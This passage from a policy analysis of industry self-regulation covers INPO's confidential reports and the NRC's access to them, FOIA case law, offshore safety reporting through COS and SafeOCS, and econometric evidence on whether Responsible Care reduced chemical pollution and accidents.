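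GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had done. The NRC partly followed this recommendation. By 2007, it had agreed with INPO that an INPO report could be one reason for dropping a notice, but not the only one.

### What the NRC may read

The NRC and INPO set out what they will share in a memorandum of agreement. The current version dates from 1 December 2022, and in 2026 the NRC ordered a review of it. The terms below come from an earlier version, the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007). The two organisations revised that version in 2010 only to change the name of the event programme, according to Andersen's *Updated Memorandum of Agreement* (2010).

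| INPO's information | What the NRC could do with it | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| **Event reports** | Let its staff read them on an internal network | Nothing |
| **Plant evaluation reports** | Read them at the plant or at INPO's office in Atlanta | Nothing |
| **Performance figures** | Use them in decisions about a plant, after checking them with the plant | Results for the whole industry, and each plant's radiation exposure |
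| **Training accreditation** | Read reports, and observe visits and some board meetings | The criteria for accreditation |

The agreement was not legally binding, and the NRC could depart from it whenever its duties required. But the NRC expected to let INPO handle most of the faults that INPO found. It would intervene to get a fault corrected only if the fault was significant for safety and the NRC had no other reasonable way to do its job.

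In 1990 a congressional subcommittee complained that the NRC had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire without reviewing some of INPO's reports on it. The NRC then began requiring its inspectors to read every INPO evaluation of their plants, record that they had done so, and tell their managers about any significant differences from the NRC's own findings. It barred them from keeping the reports, copying them or using them as a basis for regulatory action.

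A federal agency may have to release documents in its possession under the Freedom of Information Act. If an inspector reads a report and hands it back, the agency has no copy to release. This also makes it hard to establish later what the inspector knew, which would matter after an accident.

NRC staff told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that inspectors usually already knew about any serious problem. The staff could not name a case in which an evaluation had led them to act. If the written reports were that general, the NRC lost little by not keeping them, but they were also not very revealing despite being secret. INPO may have saved its frankest criticism for private meetings with chief executives.

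### The Critical Mass case

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an arm of the campaign group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for copies of INPO's event reports. INPO sent these analyses to all its members, and they were separate from its evaluations of individual plants. It had been giving them to the NRC since 1982 on condition that the agency did not pass them on without INPO's consent. The NRC refused the request, and the project sued.

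The fourth of the Freedom of Information Act's nine exemptions protects confidential commercial information. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had held in 1974 that information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC relied mainly on the first of these grounds. Because it had the power to demand the information, the dispute became about quality, and whether plant employees would still speak candidly if they knew the public might read what they said.

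A trial judge ruled for the NRC in 1986. In 1987 an appeals panel, in an opinion by Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, sent the case back for evidence of exactly how disclosure would harm the reports. The trial court ruled for the NRC again, and in 1991 another panel found the evidence still insufficient. But two of its three judges suggested that the full court reconsider the test, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992).

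The full court did so in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992) and ruled for the NRC by seven to four. It kept the old test for information that companies must give the government. Information they supply voluntarily would be confidential if it was "of a kind that the provider would not customarily make available to the public". INPO did not customarily publish its event reports, so the NRC could withhold them.

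In her dissent, Ginsburg favored keeping the old test for both kinds of information. She objected that judges would no longer check whether a supplier's practice of keeping information secret was reasonable or served the purposes of the Act. Critics also feared that agencies and companies would arrange for information to be submitted "voluntarily" in order to hide it. The majority answered that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that would make the most information public.

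The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993, which left the ruling in place. Under the new test, INPO no longer had to prove that secrecy makes people more candid, so the ruling protected its reports without settling that question.

In 2019 the Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the government how much each shop received from the food stamp programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner need not show that publication would cause substantial competitive harm, even if the law required it to provide the information. Ginsburg, by then a justice, joined a partial dissent that would have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

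INPO's reports would very probably pass this test too, since INPO keeps them private and the NRC has promised to protect them. A 2016 amendment to the Act may give requesters another argument, because an agency withholding a record must now also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. But designers of a new scheme should not rely on information requests to make its results public. If the public is meant to see something, it is safer for the members' agreement or a regulation to require its publication.

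### What the offshore and chemical industries share

COS's members pool their safety figures and share lessons from incidents with each other. The government has a separate system, SafeOCS, which BSEE pays for. The federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics runs it and, by law, cannot give BSEE reports that identify the people or companies involved. Operators must report failures of blowout preventers and certain production safety equipment to SafeOCS, and can choose to send it data on other incidents and near misses. SafeOCS publishes combined results.

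In July 2022 the companies that volunteered data to SafeOCS accounted for 92 per cent of offshore production but were a small share of operators and contractors, according to the National Academies. Workers can also report to it directly, but very few do. The government modelled SafeOCS on an aviation system that receives about 100,000 reports a year.

Aviation has a far larger workforce, and the National Academies point out that pilots and other aviation workers also have legal protection when they report their own mistakes, as long as these are not crimes. SafeOCS can hide a worker's name but can't offer that protection. Workers who fear punishment may not speak up even if they are promised confidentiality, so a founder who wants candour may need rules against retaliation as much as secrecy.

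The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's association, publishes its members' safety results as percentages. *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers*, its one-page summary from 2026, reports that since 2017 members have had 24 per cent fewer "Tier 1 process safety events", the most serious class of leaks and other releases from chemical processes. It classes 88 per cent of these events as low severity. Injury and illness rates fell by 26 per cent for employees and 11 per cent for contractors.

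Figures like these are welcome but hard to use. The page does not give the number of events, so a reader can't tell whether they fell from 100 to 76 or from 1,000 to 760. The total could also fall because a company with many leaks had left the association. The page reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004, but it names no companies and does not give the number of audits that found serious problems, which would be a much better guide to how strict the auditors were.

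| | Who supplies the information | Who can see individual cases | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **INPO event reports** | Nuclear plants | Members, some other nuclear firms and the NRC | Nothing from INPO; utilities' own event reports through the NRC |
| **COS** | Member companies | COS and, for shared lessons, its members | An annual report of combined figures |
| **SafeOCS** | Offshore companies and workers | The statistics agency | Combined figures |
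| **ACC summary** | Member companies | The association | Mostly percentage changes |

### Whether COS collects enough

The specialist blog Bud's Offshore Energy credits COS with strengthening companies' safety systems and spreading good practice, but argues that it has failed to gather the data needed to assess the industry's safety. The blog compared COS's reports with government records and found that COS had counted only three of the 12 occupational deaths offshore between 2020 and 2024.

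| Year | Deaths in COS's reports | Occupational deaths in BSEE's data |
|---|---|---|
| **2020** | 2 | 4 |
| **2021** | 1 | 2 |
| **2022** | 0 | 5 |
| **2023** | 0 | 0 |
| **2024** | 0 | 1 |

COS can fairly answer part of this criticism. It reports only on its members' work and states how much of the industry's activity that covers. At least six of the nine missing deaths happened at facilities run by non-members, including four in one helicopter crash in 2022. For those years, the comparison is better evidence that too few companies belong to COS than that COS hides deaths.

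That answer does not cover the death in 2024, which according to the blog happened during an operation for a member. It also does not help anyone judge how safe the whole industry is. The companies outside COS include small operators and the contractors that do most of the work on shallow-water platforms, and a report that leaves them out may make the industry look safer than it is. The National Academies were less critical, and credited COS with defining useful measures and monitoring trends among its members.

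The blog calls for every operator to take part, by regulation if necessary, and for an organisation with no ties to an industry lobby to collect and audit the reports. It also proposes naming the companies responsible for the most serious incidents. The government's records have had gaps too. The blog complained that BSEE had posted no incident summaries for 2001 to 2012 or for 2021.

### What a body can publish without losing candour

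A body can publish facts that would come out anyway, such as deaths, large fires and major leaks, and name the companies involved, without discouraging anyone from confiding in it. It has more reason to protect what only a frank employee would reveal, such as a near miss or a supervisor who ignores warnings. Naming an operator who admitted to nearly causing a fatal explosion could make others much less willing to speak openly.

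A body can also publish its inspection methods without revealing anything about a particular member. These methods include its criteria, the size of its teams, how long they stay and how it chooses whom to interview. INPO already publishes its criteria for accrediting training.

The body can safely publish totals if the group is large enough. It should also give the number of companies and hours worked, so that readers can calculate rates and notice when members leave. If a group of five companies reports one serious leak, however, neighbours may be able to work out which company had it. The body could combine several years' figures, or members could agree in advance to let it name them. Operators can sometimes accept being named. The NRC, for example, has been free to publish each nuclear plant's radiation exposure from figures that INPO supplies.

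Overdue repairs are especially worth counting. Without describing any fault, a body could report that its members had 300 corrective actions outstanding, that 40 were late and that companies had postponed 12 of them more than twice. The number of postponements matters because a company can avoid missing a deadline by moving it. A count of missed deadlines alone might not have revealed the repeated delays at Davis-Besse.

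The body can publicly name a member that refuses an inspection without breaching confidentiality, because the member has not shared anything in confidence. The member might resign to avoid the embarrassment, so the body should also publish a list of members and announce departures.

An outside observer can vouch for work that the public cannot see. NRC staff attended 19 of the 20 meetings that INPO's training accreditation board held between May 2022 and May 2023. In its *Report on the Effectiveness of Training at Operating Power Reactors* (2023), the NRC said it still considered accreditation a reliable sign of adequate training. Readers have to trust the NRC's judgement, but they no longer have to rely on INPO's alone. The two organisations' annual meeting on the subject is also open to the public, and NRC (2026) invited observers to question its staff at the August 2026 meeting.

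Some peer reviews of nuclear plants are public in full. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of senior staff from its member countries to review plants that volunteer. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), an American plant that hosts a team gets a one-time cut of 25 or 50 per cent in certain routine NRC inspections, and the NRC's regional office is supposed to make sure that the team's report becomes public. Reviewers who know this may write more cautiously than INPO's do. Still, utilities that host a team let outsiders read what their peers think of them. Other regulators could offer fewer inspections in return for a published review, even to an industry that says its members would never agree to publication.

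## Measuring the effect of Responsible Care on chemical plants

Researchers can statistically compare the plants of Responsible Care members with those of non-members because only some chemical companies joined. They can't do the same for INPO, since every American nuclear operator belongs to it. King and Lenox counted 130 Responsible Care members among about 1,500 chemical firms in 1990, and 160 members by 1996. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the industry's plants, so both groups have plenty of plants to compare.

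Researchers also have figures that don't come from the trade association. Since 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly reports of toxic releases from individual manufacturing plants in the Toxics Release Inventory. A plant must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and, in a year, either makes or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds of one. Employers must also tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) about any accident that kills a worker or puts three or more in hospital. Both duties apply whether or not a company belongs to Responsible Care.

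The total weight of a plant's releases is a poor guide to the harm they do, because the inventory covers both phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon, and food colouring. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for highly toxic chemicals such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for mild ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

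### How members differ from other firms

Companies chose whether to join (self-selection), so members may have differed from other firms before the programme could affect them. King and Lenox found that in 1990 members were more likely to be large, to specialise in chemicals and to have well-known names, based on which companies and brands business students recognised. Members also tended to pollute more than other firms of similar size in the same line of business. Comparing the two groups that year could therefore have made Responsible Care appear to increase pollution, even though the programme had only just begun.

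Self-selection could also make the programme look more effective than it is, because a company that already planned to clean up its plants might join to get credit for work it would have done anyway. Researchers can't know in advance whether self-selection will lead them to overestimate or underestimate the programme's effect.

Researchers can remove some of the bias by comparing how much members' plants and other plants changed over the same years. Suppose members' plants released an average of 100 tonnes a year before a reform and 80 tonnes afterwards, while other plants went from 50 tonnes to 40. Emissions fell by 20 per cent in both groups, so the reform made no visible difference. This method allows for members starting out dirtier, but it is reliable only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the reform, which nobody can observe.

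Another method is to use an instrumental variable, which affects a company's chance of joining but has no other connection with the result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* If local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also comes under the programme, for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. Researchers can check whether plants like the Louisiana one pollute less than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join.

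The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana, because the pressure in New Jersey would then reduce pollution in Louisiana even without the programme. Statistical tests can catch some but not all failures of this kind, so a reader has to judge whether the argument for the instrument is believable.

### Pollution when members assessed themselves

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They predicted each plant's toxic releases for each year from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, then recorded how far its actual releases were above or below the prediction. They counted a plant as improving if its releases fell relative to the prediction.

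In the researchers' simple models, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than other firms between 1990 and 1996. The models adjusted for a firm's size, visibility and how dirty it was at the start. The difference was statistically significant, which by the usual convention means that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 per cent of the time. But the models could not adjust for anything the researchers had not measured, such as differences between products within the same branch of the industry.

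King and Lenox then tried fixed-effects models, which give each firm or plant its own baseline and so remove any differences between them that stay the same over time. Members still seemed to improve more slowly, but the gap between them and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence either way, because such models estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger add that the production figures used to estimate plant size were unreliable. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the ratio to the previous year's output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

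King and Lenox also compared total emissions in 1987–1989, before the programme, with those in 1990–1996, for firms inside and outside the association. In the simple version of this test, the yearly rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members. When they analysed individual plants, improvement at members' plants did speed up, but by less than at other plants. The gap was significant in every version, including those with fixed effects, so this test is better evidence than the earlier models that members fell behind. However, it used only three years of data from before the programme.

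The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have done more to reduce emissions at non-members than at members, perhaps by drawing the attention of campaigners and other outsiders to firms that had not joined. Members may also have reported their releases more fully than other firms in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. They would then have had fewer easy cuts left than their figures suggested.

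Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to address self-selection more thoroughly. The final version of their study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. For firms with several plants, they used the characteristics of a firm's other plants as instruments, as in the Dow example. For the full sample, they used whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began and how many plants in its branch took part. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme, and raised pollution relative to the size of the plant by 15.1 per cent.

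Members' pollution could still have fallen over time, because the average plant in the study cut its pollution by 4 per cent a year. A non-member's plant that started at 100 units in 1988 and followed this trend would have reached about 59 by 2001, while the equivalent member's plant would have been at about 68. Membership would have put it between three and four years behind the non-member's plant.

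Past membership of the association is a less convincing instrument than the characteristics of other plants. Firms that belonged before 1989 may have had older or dirtier processes, which could affect their later pollution whether or not they took part in Responsible Care. Both studies also rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, so if members reported more carefully after they joined, the better reporting would look like more pollution. Even so, neither study found any sign that membership made companies clean up faster.

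### Accidents at members' plants

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001, and 304 accidents serious enough that employers had to report them to OSHA.

In the raw figures, members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants each year, compared with 1.12 per 100 at other plants. But members' plants may have been more dangerous to begin with, so the economists used an instrument for membership, the share of a firm's toxic releases that the law classes as hazardous air pollutants.

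Federal rules already required firms to install strict controls on these pollutants. A firm that released a lot of them could therefore join Responsible Care and promise to reduce pollution at little extra cost. The economists argue that the controls have no direct effect on accidents, since equipment that burns or absorbs gases before they leave a plant does not stop a worker from falling or a tank from overheating. However, a firm's mix of chemicals may affect how dangerous its plants are. The economists tried to account for this by adjusting for how polluting each plant and its branch of the industry were, along with the plant's size, unions, past inspections and neighbourhood.

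Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's main estimate is that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 members' plants. They modelled the rate as 4.31 without the programme and 1.32 with it, a fall of about 69 per cent.

The rate of 4.31 is the model's estimate for members' plants without Responsible Care, not an observed rate, and it is almost four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. Members' plants had roughly 126 accidents in the sample. The model implies that without the programme they would have had about 340, more than the 304 that members and non-members had in total. For this estimate to be right, the companies that joined must have been far more accident-prone than the rest, and the programme must have reduced their accident rate almost to that of non-members.

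The economists separately analysed the 212 of the 304 accidents that involved dangerous processes or broke safety rules related to the Responsible Care codes. They estimated that members' plants would have had 6.70 of these accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme and 0.95 with it. The 6.70 can't be taken literally, because it is higher than the estimate of 4.31 for accidents of every kind, which include these. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the discrepancy could be due to chance. The estimated falls in all accidents and in this subset miss the usual standard of statistical significance and meet only a looser one, which accepts a 10 per cent risk of being misled by chance. The estimated fall in fatal accidents was not significant even by that standard.

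The economists also matched each member's plant with non-members' plants with similar measured characteristics, and found a much smaller fall of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Members' plants actually had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, so this estimate implies a cut of a little under 30 per cent from the rate expected without Responsible Care. Matching can't account for differences that the researchers did not measure, but its result does not require members' plants to have been extraordinarily dangerous.

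The estimated savings depend heavily on the method used. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran took an average of $26 million in property damage per accident from other studies and applied it to 1,037 members' plants. Their matching estimate gives savings of about $180 million a year, and their main estimate gives about $800 million. Even the lower figure may be too high, since the accidents they counted include falls and other injuries that would not damage a plant.

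### What changed when certification became compulsory

All these results cover the years before certification became compulsory in 2005. The change let researchers test whether independent checks made the programme work better.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants, using instrumental variables to account for companies choosing whether to join. On average, certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions in a variety of models.

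In a draft of the same research, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that, before adjusting for anything else, the gap in emissions between members' and non-members' plants had narrowed by 58,000 pounds per plant. This figure is a misleading measure of certification's effect because members' plants had higher emissions to start with, so the same percentage cut removed more pounds. The researchers could not tell the two groups' percentage improvements apart. They also found some evidence of larger cuts at certified plants in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have taken several years to have an effect.

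*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined the same question for accidents, using a sample of 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms, again from 1996 to 2010. It found no significant effect on either the probability or the severity of accidents.

Serious accidents are so rare that a test like this could easily miss a useful improvement. In an earlier draft, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) counted only 150 accidents at 1,460 plants in 16 years, 55 of them at members' plants. Members' plants had none in 2004 or 2009 and seven in 2006. The draft's main estimate of the effect of certification was close to zero, but the margin of error ran from a cut of about half in members' accident rate to an increase of about three-quarters. These results don't rule out that certification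 prevented many accidents, but they make it unlikely that it prevented nearly all of them.

Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, found that Responsible Care members had fewer planned OSHA inspections than other firms, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower. If planned inspections prevent accidents, having fewer of them may have offset part of any safety gain from the programme. The accident studies would largely miss this effect because they adjust for past inspections.

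| Study | Sample | Years | Method | Result for members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **King and Lenox** | 3,606 plants | 1987–1996 | Simple and fixed-effects models; before-and-after comparison | Slower improvement in pollution, though not significantly so in the fixed-effects models for 1990–1996 |
| **Gamper-Rabindran and Finger** | 3,278 plants | 1988–2001 | Instruments | Pollution 15.9% higher |
| **Finger and Gamper-Rabindran** | 2,963 plants | 1988–2001 | Instrument; matching | 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, or 0.66 with matching |
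| **Vidovic and colleagues** | 821 plants | 1996–2010 | Before-and-after comparison; instruments | No significant effect of certification on emissions |
| **Li and colleagues** | 1,136 plants | 1996–2010 | Before-and-after comparison; correction for self-selection | No significant effect of certification on accidents |

### Why accidents might fall while pollution did not

Taken at face value, the two studies of 1988 to 2001 mean that Responsible Care made plants safer for workers but more polluting. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to how much each improvement benefits the company. Avoiding accidents saves a company money on liability and insurance, and managers may be able to do this largely by being more attentive. Responsible Care's signed annual reports and pressure from other executives could have encouraged that. Workers also have obvious reasons to cooperate.

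Cutting pollution often requires new equipment or a redesigned process. Many of the chemicals in the inventory had no legal limits, so a company might spend a lot to reduce them and get little in return. Because the code set no targets, a company could choose to do very little.

This is plausible, but it assumes that managers had been overlooking available savings. Li and colleagues used a similar idea in their 2014 draft to explain why certification did not reduce accidents. They suggested that safety was in every plant's interest, so both members and non-members would follow good practice without an auditor. If self-interest can explain either a large effect or no effect, it can't help us decide which occurred.

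Changes in the law may explain why an early effect on accidents would fade. In 1992, OSHA introduced a standard for managing dangerous chemical processes that also applied to non-members. According to the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, government rules covered 13 per cent of the original Responsible Care activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. A member that followed the codes in 1990 might have been doing much more than its competitors, but only about as much as them ten years later, even if its own plants were as safe as ever.

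Better reporting could produce the same pattern. A company that looked after its plants more carefully might have fewer accidents and find leaks it had never measured. Its reported pollution would then rise while its plants became safer. None of the studies tests this directly. Researchers could do so by comparing companies' reports with independent measurements of the air around their plants.

The accident result may also depend heavily on the instrument used, a firm's share of hazardous air pollutants. In an appendix, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) reran a version of the original accident model on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership. Firms with a larger share of these pollutants were more likely to join Responsible Care in the original study but, if anything, less likely in the later data.

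The two teams expected the instrument to affect membership in opposite directions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reasoned that firms already paying for strict controls could join cheaply. Li and colleagues reasoned in their draft that such firms would not want to take on further costs. Both arguments are sensible, so it is hard to be confident in either.

Over the whole of the later period, the connection between the instrument and membership was also too weak to distinguish from chance. When an instrument hardly affects who joins, researchers have very little to compare, and small chance differences between firms can produce large estimated effects. For 2005 to 2010, the re-run model did show fewer accidents at members' plants, by the looser standard of significance. But the instrument had almost no connection with membership in those years, so this result is weak evidence that certification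 reduced accidents.

The re-run does not refute the original study, because it used different plants and mostly later years, and the programme may have helped most at the start. The instrument was also strongly linked to membership in the original study. Responsible Care plausibly prevented some accidents in its first decade, but the 69 per cent figure depends too heavily on one instrument for the founder of a new scheme to expect a similar effect. The evidence that self-assessment failed to speed up pollution cuts is stronger, because it does not depend on a single method.

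### The association's own figures

The American Chemistry Council's results look better than the researchers'. Besides the falls in injuries and serious leaks since 2017 that it reported in 2026, the council reports 26 per cent fewer distribution incidents and three successive years of record low employee injury rates. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) gives a 6 per cent fall in hazardous air pollutants, also since 2017. Greenhouse gas emissions fell by 14 per cent relative to output, and sulphur oxides by 39 per cent.

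These figures do not contradict the studies. The certification studies end in 2010, seven years before the association's comparison begins, so they could not cover the new codes on process safety and product safety that the association approved in 2012. Responsible Care may well work better now than it did during the years studied.

But a trend among members alone can't show that it does, because it leaves out what would have happened without the programme. Emissions fell at both members' and non-members' plants between 1996 and 2010, so members could have published a steady improvement throughout a period when certification had no detectable effect. The recent 6 per cent fall in hazardous air pollutants would be impressive if other chemical plants had increased theirs, but would suggest that members were falling behind if other plants had cut theirs by 15 per cent.

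The group of companies behind the figures also changes. In the American Chemistry Council's 2024 environmental summary, emissions of hazardous air pollutants were 2 per cent higher than in 2017, but 14 per cent more plants were reporting them, so emissions per reporting plant had fallen by about a tenth. The 2025 edition reported a 6 per cent fall in the total, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from cleaner plants and how much from a different set of plants. Sulphur oxide figures can't be compared between the two editions, because the first gave total emissions and the second gave emissions relative to output.

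Elsewhere the American Chemistry Council compares its members with other companies, describing them as four times safer than American manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the wider chemical business. This is better evidence than a trend alone, but self-selection is again a problem. Members are larger than most chemical companies, and may have been safer for their workers before they joined or for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care.

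The comparison also depends on whether one counts serious accidents per plant or injuries per hour worked. In the older studies, members had more serious accidents per plant than non-members. Injury rates are usually per hour worked, so a large plant can have a low rate and still be more likely than a small one to have a fatal accident in any given year. A worker choosing an employer would care more about the injury rate, while a family living next to the plant might care more about how many serious accidents it has.

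Critics who argue that Responsible Care failed have made the same mistake as the association that claims it succeeded. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Irresponsible Care* counted at least 25,188 accidents at members' sites between 1990 and 2003, or about five a day, and found no decline. This total is much larger than the 304 accidents in the OSHA data because it comes from a national database that includes everything from an oil sheen on water to a major disaster. The report covered only members and did not show how accident numbers had changed elsewhere, so its figures are no better evidence of the programme's effect than the association's.

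Researchers could run the missing comparison for recent years, since the EPA still collects data on releases from both members and non-members, but they would need to know which companies belonged in each year. Andrew King gave later researchers the membership list for 1988 to 2001, and the association's website listed certified companies from 2005. Li and colleagues repeatedly asked the association by phone and email about the years between, but it refused to tell them. They had to assume that any company on both lists had stayed a member throughout. If the association published its past membership lists, which would take little effort, researchers could test whether the programme works.

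## Judging safety results in nuclear power and offshore drilling

Every US nuclear plant operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Comparing safety before and after INPO's founding doesn't isolate its effect either, because the accident at Three Mile Island also led to new government rules.

Offshore oil has many companies outside COS to compare with members, but the most serious accidents are too rare for a useful comparison. There has been no blowout similar to Deepwater Horizon since 2010, according to *Ten Years Into the Gulf Research Program* in Issues in Science and Technology. If the industry used to face a 1 in 20 chance of such a blowout each year, and the reforms after 2010 halved it, the chance of 16 years without one would be 67 per cent, compared with 44 per cent without the reforms. The years since 2010 are therefore only weak evidence that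 the reforms worked. It would take almost 60 years without such a blowout before the chance of that happening without the reforms fell below 5 per cent.

The offshore oil industry has gone a long time without a major disaster before. An explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, and an accident in the Gulf of Mexico killed seven the next year. According to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023), about 20 years then passed before a major blowout off Australia in 2009 and Deepwater Horizon in 2010. Anyone who judged the industry's safety in 2008 by its lack of recent disasters would have been too optimistic.

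Assessors have to count smaller events, such as equipment failures and injuries, and decide which are related to the risk of a disaster.

### The nuclear record

American reactors have become much more reliable. In 1980 they generated about 56 per cent of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year, and they now generate more than 90 per cent. The total radiation dose to workers at an average reactor has fallen by about 90 per cent, though the early doses were unusually high, partly because workers were modifying plants after Three Mile Island.

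A reliable reactor needs its safety equipment less often, though it is not necessarily safe. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) has more direct evidence on safety for 2000 to 2024. It counts scrams, or rapid reactor shutdowns, and "accident sequence precursors", which are events that could be a step towards a serious accident, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of important equipment.

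| Measure | Periods compared | Change in yearly number |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident precursors** | 2000 to 2024 | Down about 60% |
| **Scrams** | First five years against the years since 2020 | Down about half |
| **Inspection findings above the lowest level of significance** | 2000–2014 against the years since 2015 | Down about 70% |
| **Performance indicators outside the normal range** | 2000–2014 against 2015–2024 | Down 86% |

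NRC staff compiled these figures to support a cut in inspections, so they had a reason to present the industry's record favourably. But scrams are hard to miscount, and the criteria for precursors have stayed fairly constant. The staff also acknowledged that scrams had risen slightly late in the period.

Inspection findings are a less reliable measure, because their number depends partly on the inspectors. Minor findings by NRC inspectors fell steeply between 2015 and 2020, after the agency trained its regional offices to apply the same threshold, then rose as inspections recovered from the pandemic. Minor faults discovered because they affected the plant fell by only 25 to 50 per cent over about 20 years. More serious findings fell partly because the NRC changed some of its security thresholds and partly because utilities modified their plants so that any given equipment failure was less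 dangerous. Those plants could therefore have received fewer serious findings even if their staff made as many mistakes as before.

Reactors have almost certainly become safer since 2000. But INPO was already 20 years old by then, so the NRC's figures can't show what difference its founding made.

### Rees's case for INPO

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the best-known argument that INPO transformed the nuclear industry. Drawing on interviews with people in the industry, Rees describes how INPO gave nuclear managers a shared idea of how a responsible operator behaves, and how chief executives then pressed one another to live up to it. Rees calls this "communitarian regulation" and considers it a surprising success. The book also covers INPO's work on learning from accidents and making plant staff more professional.

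Interviews are good evidence of how a scheme works because they provide details that are missing from counts of scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns). A plant manager can explain that an evaluator's criticism led to a change in maintenance, or that a chief executive returned from an INPO conference and asked hard questions.

Managers' accounts are weak evidence of how large INPO's effect was. People who have spent years on a safety programme are likely to believe in it, and even an honest manager can't know what the plant would have done without INPO. Some of the changes that managers credited to INPO might have come a year or two later under pressure from the NRC. At Peach Bottom, for example, INPO pressed the company for more than two years before the NRC shut the plant.

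Rees's book came out in 1994, so it can't explain the improvement since 2000 or take account of the corrosion at Davis-Besse. An appendix gives safety indicators, but because they cover the whole industry, they can't separate INPO's influence from other changes at the time.

### Other reasons reactors became safer

Government regulation is the most obvious rival explanation for the improvement. After Three Mile Island, the NRC demanded changes to equipment, operator training and emergency plans. These rules applied to the same plants as INPO's programme and arrived at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The NRC also permanently stations at least two inspectors at every site. Its routine inspections took about 2,165 hours a year per site in 2000 and 2,012 hours shortly before the proposed cut, so INPO was never the only inspector during the years of improvement.

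The NRC's staff attribute the improvement to plant modifications, better maintenance, extra layers of safety equipment and fewer single faults that can disable a plant. They do not list INPO, but this is only weak evidence that it didn't help, because INPO may have persuaded utilities to improve their maintenance or told them which faults to look for.

Operators would also have learned from experience without INPO. A crew that has run the same reactor for 20 years knows its weaknesses better than a new crew does. INPO probably sped up this learning by circulating reports of events at other plants, but nobody has measured by how much.

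Plant closures explain only a little of the 60 per cent fall in precursors. Since 2000, 13 reactors have closed and four have started or restarted, which reduced the number of reactors by about 9 per cent. The NRC found essentially the same trends when it calculated them per reactor. Closing the worst plants would also improve the average, but the 13 closed reactors would have needed more than ten times as many precursors each as the others to account for the whole fall.

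Changes of ownership are a stronger explanation. As states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that made their money selling power at market prices. The economist Catherine Hausman compared reactors that changed hands with reactors that did not, before and after the sales, and found in 2014 that safety had improved at the reactors that were sold. They also generated more electricity. Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

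INPO inspected both groups of reactors, so its presence alone can't explain why one group improved more. An owner that loses money whenever a reactor stops has its own reason to prevent breakdowns. But INPO may have helped keep the new owners from cutting corners, in which case the sales might have turned out worse without it.

INPO probably helped make reactors safer. Its evaluators found faults, its warnings sometimes reached plants before the government's, and managers say they changed their behaviour because of it. But the safety figures would look much the same whether INPO was responsible for a tenth of the improvement or half of it.

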